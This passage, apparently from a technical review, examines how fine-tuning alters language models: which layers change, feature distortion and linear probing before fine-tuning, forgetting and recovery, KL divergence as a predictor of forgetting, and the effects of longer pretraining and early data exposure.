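- In Jain and colleagues' small models, the wrappers were often in the second half of the network.

Pandere and colleagues found the heads that handle contradictions in the upper half of the network, both before and after instruction tuning, and their median position moved by at most two layers. They also cite work from 2024 in which instruction tuning mainly changed the lower and middle layers. The part of a network that performs a task need not be the part that training changes most, because changes in lower layers can alter the input to the upper heads.

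Some of the disagreement comes from what the studies measured. Merchant and colleagues compared BERT's activations, while Mukherjee and colleagues counted the weights that changed. Each layer receives the output of the layers below it, so differences in activations can build up towards the top even if training changes the weights in every layer by the same amount. The two findings could therefore describe the same kind of change.

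This cannot explain the experiments that froze BERT's lower layers. The nearest equivalent in large models gave a different result. Adewuyi and colleagues trained only 1% of the weights, chosen from the last layer alone, from the first layer alone, or at random from all layers. The random selection did best on every task and model they tried.

The kind of task may partly explain this. A BERT classifier produces one answer, from a new head attached to the top layer. A text-generating model produces hundreds or thousands of tokens, and each one becomes input for the next. A small change in a middle layer can make it write a word such as "wait", which redirects the rest of the answer. The backtracking direction worked best around layer 10 of 32.

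The top-layer prediction therefore failed as a general rule, although the lowest layers were again the most stable in Wang and colleagues' supervised experiments. The parsing experiments on BERT had already shown exceptions. Mukherjee and colleagues' 2025 paper gives the clearest evidence of evenly spread changes but cites neither Merchant's nor Kovaleva's study of BERT's layers.

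## How the distortion findings held up in large language models

In Kumar and colleagues' account, feature distortion starts with a random head. Large language models usually keep their pretrained output layer when fine-tuned, yet they often forget a good deal, so a random head can't be the whole cause.

### Fine-tuning without a new head

The theorem's minimum error on unfamiliar inputs depends on φ, which measures how wrong the starting head is. With a well-fitting head, φ is close to zero and the minimum disappears. Kumar and colleagues note that fine-tuning from a perfect head might not raise the error on unfamiliar inputs. The actual error can still be above zero when the minimum is zero.

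The earlier example with two input numbers shows how full fine-tuning can still change the effect of an input that the new training data never varies. Suppose pretraining has produced the feature 0.707x₁ + 0.707x₂, where the weight on x₁ is b₁, and a head v of 1.414, so the network outputs x₁ + x₂. A new task requires an output of 2 for (1, 0) instead of 1, and x₂ is 0 in all its training data. Full fine-tuning keeps v² − b₁² at 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and must reach v·b₁ = 2, which gives v = 1.70 and b₁ = 1.18. The output for (0, 1) therefore rises from 1 to 1.20.

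That is too much if the network should still output 1 for (0, 1), because it has then forgotten something, and too little if the new task requires 2 there as well. Training only the head would give exactly 2, which is ideal for the new task but worse for the old one. Kumar and colleagues tested the new task on unfamiliar inputs, whereas most studies of large language models test old tasks, so the two kinds of damage need not occur together.

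For deep networks, Tomihari and Sato derive an approximation in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*. Early in fine-tuning, the features of an input x change by about

η · Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) · V₀ᵀ · δᵢ

Apart from the learning rate η, these are the three factors Ren and colleagues had identified. Θ(x, xᵢ) measures how strongly an update on training example i affects the features of x, V₀ is the starting head, and δᵢ is the correct label minus the predicted probabilities. With a random head, δᵢ is large on every example, even if the features are good.

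With a pretrained output layer, δ depends on the training text. Suppose the model predicts "tea" with probability 0.9 and "coffee" with probability 0.1. If the text has "tea" nine times out of ten, δ for "tea" is 0.1 nine times and −0.9 once, which averages to zero. If the text always has "coffee", δ for "coffee" is 0.9 every time. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) derives the same average in a different way, using a simplified model in which the first training step is proportional to each token's new probability minus its old one.

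When a model has no random head, the theory predicts that fine-tuning on text the model could have generated will change it little, and that text it was less likely to generate will change it more.

### Linear probing first in a language model

Tomihari and Sato tested LP-FT on RoBERTa-base, which still needs a new head for each task. They trained it to judge the sentiment of Amazon reviews and tested it on three other sentiment datasets. The scores are accuracies averaged over five seeds:

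| Method | Amazon (familiar) | DynaSent | SemEval | SST-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 83.0 | 42.7 | 50.0 | 56.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 88.7 | 44.3 | 52.2 | 72.5 |
| LP-FT | 88.9 | 45.4 | 52.0 | 73.8 |
| LoRA | 86.1 | 46.7 | 55.3 | 72.9 |
| Linear probing, then LoRA | 88.2 | 43.4 | 48.8 | 72.3 |

On unfamiliar text, linear probing did worse than full fine-tuning by 6.5 points on average, whereas on images it did better on average. LP-FT changed the features only a seventh to a tenth as much as full fine-tuning did, but was only 0.7 points more accurate on the unfamiliar datasets. LoRA alone did best on these datasets, and probing first lowered its average by more than 3 points. Many of these differences are within the variation between seeds.

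Results were also mixed on eight GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks: LP-FT beat full fine-tuning on five, lost on two and tied on one. The largest gain, 3.2 points, came on a test set of 57 examples, so it amounts to about two more correct answers.

The measurements reproduce one sign of distortion. Under full fine-tuning, features moved more on Amazon reviews (19.4) than on the unfamiliar datasets (16.8 to 18.4). But features can change less even without an accurate head, as they did when Tomihari and Sato enlarged the random head before ordinary fine-tuning. In their text experiments, preventing feature change brought little of the benefit that Kumar and colleagues found with images.

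### Narrow training and lost abilities

The distortion view predicts that training on narrow data lowers accuracy on other data. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal measured this loss in Qwen 2.5, a model with 3 billion weights. They trained it on mathematics, science questions or using software tools, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, programming and instruction following. Under supervised fine-tuning, even small gains in mathematics came with a sharp drop on the benchmarks. They also trained models with 7 and 14 billion weights on science questions. These larger models started with better general abilities but showed the same trade-off.

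A lower score after fine-tuning does not prove that the model has lost the ability. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2023), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, argue that fine-tuning displaces abilities and that a different prompt can recover them. Luo and colleagues cite this work as evidence for an early stage of fine-tuning in which the model's behaviour has changed but the underlying representations are mostly intact.

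To follow both over time, Luo and colleagues pretrained small Transformers on an invented grammar with four levels. In one version, each symbol could expand into any of six interchangeable pairs of lower-level symbols, much as one idea can have several wordings. They then fine-tuned the models on text that used only three of the six pairs. At first, about half of the expansions in the models' output used the three omitted pairs, but that share soon fell almost to zero at every level.

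When Luo and colleagues replaced a permitted expansion in the input with a deleted one of the same meaning, however, the model's hidden states barely changed. The model could also still use deleted expansions in the input to predict what came next. Both abilities faded only after orders of magnitude more training.

The two kinds of forgetting also depended differently on the learning rate, η. Adam changes each weight by roughly η per step. If the steps keep the same direction, the weight moves about ηt in t steps, but if their directions are random, it moves only about η√t. With a learning rate ten times lower, covering the same distance takes ten times as many steps in the first case and a hundred times as many in the second. The change in output followed the first pattern, and the fading of representations followed the second. Luo and colleagues conclude that random variation between training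 batches gradually makes the representations fade. Radiya-Dixit and Wang had found the same square-root growth in the distance that BERT's weights moved.

A further test supports this explanation. Luo and colleagues changed the loss so that tokens to which the model already assigned very low probability no longer affected training. The output stopped changing, but the representations faded just as before.

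They found a similar sequence in ordinary language. A small model pretrained on English and French stopped writing French well before 100 steps of training on English alone, but its representations of French sentences deteriorated only after step 100. Retraining on French restored the language immediately if it began before the deterioration, and relearning was much harder afterwards. In two programming models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, they saw this delay between the change in output and the damage to representations only in limited cases. Their main experiments also only narrowed the range of permitted text and taught the models nothing new.

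Forgetting caused by learning new facts can partly reverse. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) report in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* that a model's recall of old facts collapsed, recovered while training continued on new facts alone, and later declined permanently. Removing a single direction from each weight update in a pretrained language model restored recall of old facts, so much of the initial forgetting came from a shift that many facts shared. Rosenfeld and colleagues had likewise found that simple changes in how features vary explained much of the mismatch between heads for different kinds of picture.

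The prediction that narrow training reduces accuracy elsewhere held in large language models, with two differences. The drop occurs even without a randomly initialized head, and much of the lost accuracy is recoverable early in training, though it may not be after longer training.

### Closeness to the starting model

Methods such as L2-SP assume that a network keeps more of its abilities if it stays close to its pretrained weights. Shenfeld and colleagues tested several measures of closeness and found that a model's outputs predicted forgetting much better than its weights. Their measure is the KL divergence between the original model π₀ and the fine-tuned model π:

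KL(π₀‖π) = Σ_y π₀(y) · log(π₀(y) / π(y))

The sum runs over possible answers y, and the final figure is an average over inputs from the new task. No data from old tasks are needed.

Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C. The original model gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. One fine-tuned model gives 0.74, 0.25 and 0.01, and another gives 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. Both fine-tuned models are right 99% of the time, but the first has a KL divergence of 0.43 from the original model and the second has one of 2.74.

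Reinforcement learning tends towards the first solution because it trains on the model's own answers, and discarding the wrong ones leaves A three times as common as B. Supervised training on examples whose answer is always B leads to the second solution. In the experiments on Qwen 2.5, reinforcement learning left the benchmark scores nearly unchanged at the same accuracy on the new task, even without an explicit penalty on KL divergence. A robot-control model with 7 billion weights showed the same contrast.

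To compare many possible predictors, Shenfeld and colleagues built a much smaller test. They pretrained a three-layer network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it to say whether a digit was odd or even. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even one. Forgetting was the loss of accuracy on clothing. The table gives the R² with which each measure predicted it:

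| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(π₀‖π) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(π‖π₀) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Change in activations (Euclidean) | 0.55 |
| Change in weights, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Change in weights (sum of absolute changes) | 0.34 |

In the language models, KL divergence predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.71. That is still a strong relationship, but it leaves more unexplained.

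Two further experiments suggest that the answers used for training matter more than the training method. In the digit test, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the correct labels with the lowest possible KL divergence, and a network trained on them with supervision forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning also matched that network's trade-off.

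Lai and colleagues (2025) had proposed another explanation, that models forget less with reinforcement learning because they also learn from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on science questions. Training only on the model's own correct answers worked about as well as full reinforcement learning. A method that used wrong answers from another model behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

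Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified setting, reinforcement learning converges to the correct solution closest to the original model. But the proof uses KL(π‖π₀) to measure closeness, while KL(π₀‖π) was the better predictor of forgetting. It also assumes a convex family of models, which neural networks generally do not form. Shenfeld and colleagues do not explain why a larger divergence on the new task should damage other abilities.

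The KL divergence on the new task could miss slow damage in long training runs. In a later altered-loss experiment by Luo and colleagues, representations kept fading after the output had settled, and the KL divergence would probably have stayed nearly constant during that time.

Staying close to the pretrained weights does help preserve representations. In Luo and colleagues' models, a penalty on distance from those weights slowed the fading of representations and could prevent it, although deleted expansions still vanished from the output as quickly as before. Ordinary weight decay could speed up the fading. It acts over roughly 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay, so with η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1 it acts over about 100,000 steps.

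Keeping a model close to its starting point does preserve its abilities, so this prediction also held, though with changes. Closeness in outputs better indicates whether a model's behaviour is preserved, while closeness in weights can protect its representations during long training.

### Longer pretraining and earlier exposure

In large language models, longer pretraining can make fine-tuning more damaging. By contrast, Kumar and colleagues found that better pretraining improved transfer in image models, raising accuracy under both linear probing and fine-tuning.

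Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned saved versions of OLMo-1B, a model with about 1 billion weights. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, though, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3% lower at following instructions than the 2.3-trillion-token version. It was also about 2% worse on ARC, a set of science questions, and overall did no better than a version with half as much pretraining. They chose the learning rate separately for each version, so a single unsuitable rate cannot explain the result.

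The saved versions all came from one training run, in which the learning rate fell over time. To remove that complication, Springer and colleagues pretrained separate models with 15 to 90 million weights, each with a complete learning-rate schedule. Adding the same amount of random noise to the weights did more harm after longer pretraining, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. Longer pretraining improves the original model but also makes it more sensitive to changes in its weights. Once the sensitivity grows faster than the model improves, more pretraining makes the fine-tuned model worse. Lower learning rates in fine-tuning postpone that point but can also limit what the model learns.

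The decline did not appear in 7-billion-weight models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Those models were trained on at most about 430 tokens per weight, compared with roughly 3,000 for OLMo-1B, so they may not have reached the point where the decline begins.

This differs from what Deng and colleagues found in image networks, where full fine-tuning usually worked best from late versions and only linear probing worked best from versions partway through pretraining. Part of the difference comes from what each study measured. Deng and colleagues tested accuracy on the target task. When Springer and colleagues taught OLMo-1B to work with pictures, the target score also kept rising with longer pretraining, while the losses on other tasks grew. But on instruction following, the target score itself fell, which the image results had not suggested.

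Springer and colleagues cite the 2022 distortion paper for the idea that fine-tuning can damage pretrained knowledge, and Aditi Raghunathan co-wrote both papers. But the noise experiment by Springer and colleagues points to a broader weakness, because randomly changing the weights involves neither a new head nor narrow training data.

The content of pretraining can matter as well as its length. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) studied models that were pretrained on web text, post-trained on a target dataset, and then fine-tuned on something else. They asked whether a model keeps the target ability better if the pretraining mix includes some of the target data.

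The theory uses a two-layer linear network in which each feature's strength is the product of its own two weights, a and b. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the other, so if both are exactly zero, neither can change. Post-training therefore cannot create a feature that is absent at the start, and has to alter features that other tasks share. Later fine-tuning changes those shared features again and erases the new ability.

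If pretraining includes some target data, the network can form features that only the target task uses. Fine-tuning data do not activate these features, so the gradient does not change them. In Kumar and colleagues' theory, fine-tuning also leaves some directions unchanged, but this causes errors because one head must work with both changed and unchanged features. Feng and colleagues assume that all tasks share the same set of separate features, so changing one feature does not disrupt the others.

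The claim that post-training cannot create features holds only when a and b start at exactly zero. If both start at 0.001, they can grow, though slowly at first. Boursier and Flammarion's network learned a new feature this way, from a unit with very small starting weights. Feng and colleagues' theory therefore works better as an account of which features post-training changes first than as a limit on what it can learn.

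Feng and colleagues pretrained models with 135 million weights on about 10 billion tokens, which included anywhere from none to all of a music dataset. They then post-trained each model on that dataset until it stopped improving, and fine-tuned it on chemistry texts. Immediately after post-training, the models predicted music texts about equally well. After the chemistry training, the models pretrained on more of the music dataset had lost less of that ability.

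Extra training on the music data could explain this, so another experiment gave every model exactly one pass over that data, split between pretraining and post-training. Moving more of the data into pretraining made the model worse at music immediately after post-training, but better at it after the chemistry stage. A developer who cares about music performance at both points would divide the data between pretraining and post-training.

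Early exposure improved the trade-off between old and new abilities in all four dataset combinations tested at this size. In models with 1 billion weights, it helped in most combinations. When the target was FLAN, a collection of instructions, early exposure did not noticeably improve the balance between keeping what the model had learned from FLAN and learning the next task, but it did help the model retain more of its general language ability. With Tulu 3, a newer and more varied instruction collection, early exposure did improve that balance.

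Feng and colleagues also examined OLMo 2, a public model with 7 billion weights, after further training on chemistry. The model showed less forgetting on familiar instruction examples, meaning those that the original pretrained model already predicted well. Among examples that the instruction-tuned model predicted equally well before the chemistry stage, forgetting was about a quarter as large for familiar examples as for unfamiliar ones. This comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments, because familiar examples may differ from unfamiliar ones in other ways.

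The prediction failed in OLMo-1B and the smaller models when applied to the amount of pretraining, but it held better when applied to what the pretraining covers. Coverage was also a condition of Kumar and colleagues' theory, which requires that the pretrained features already suit the inputs the network will later receive.
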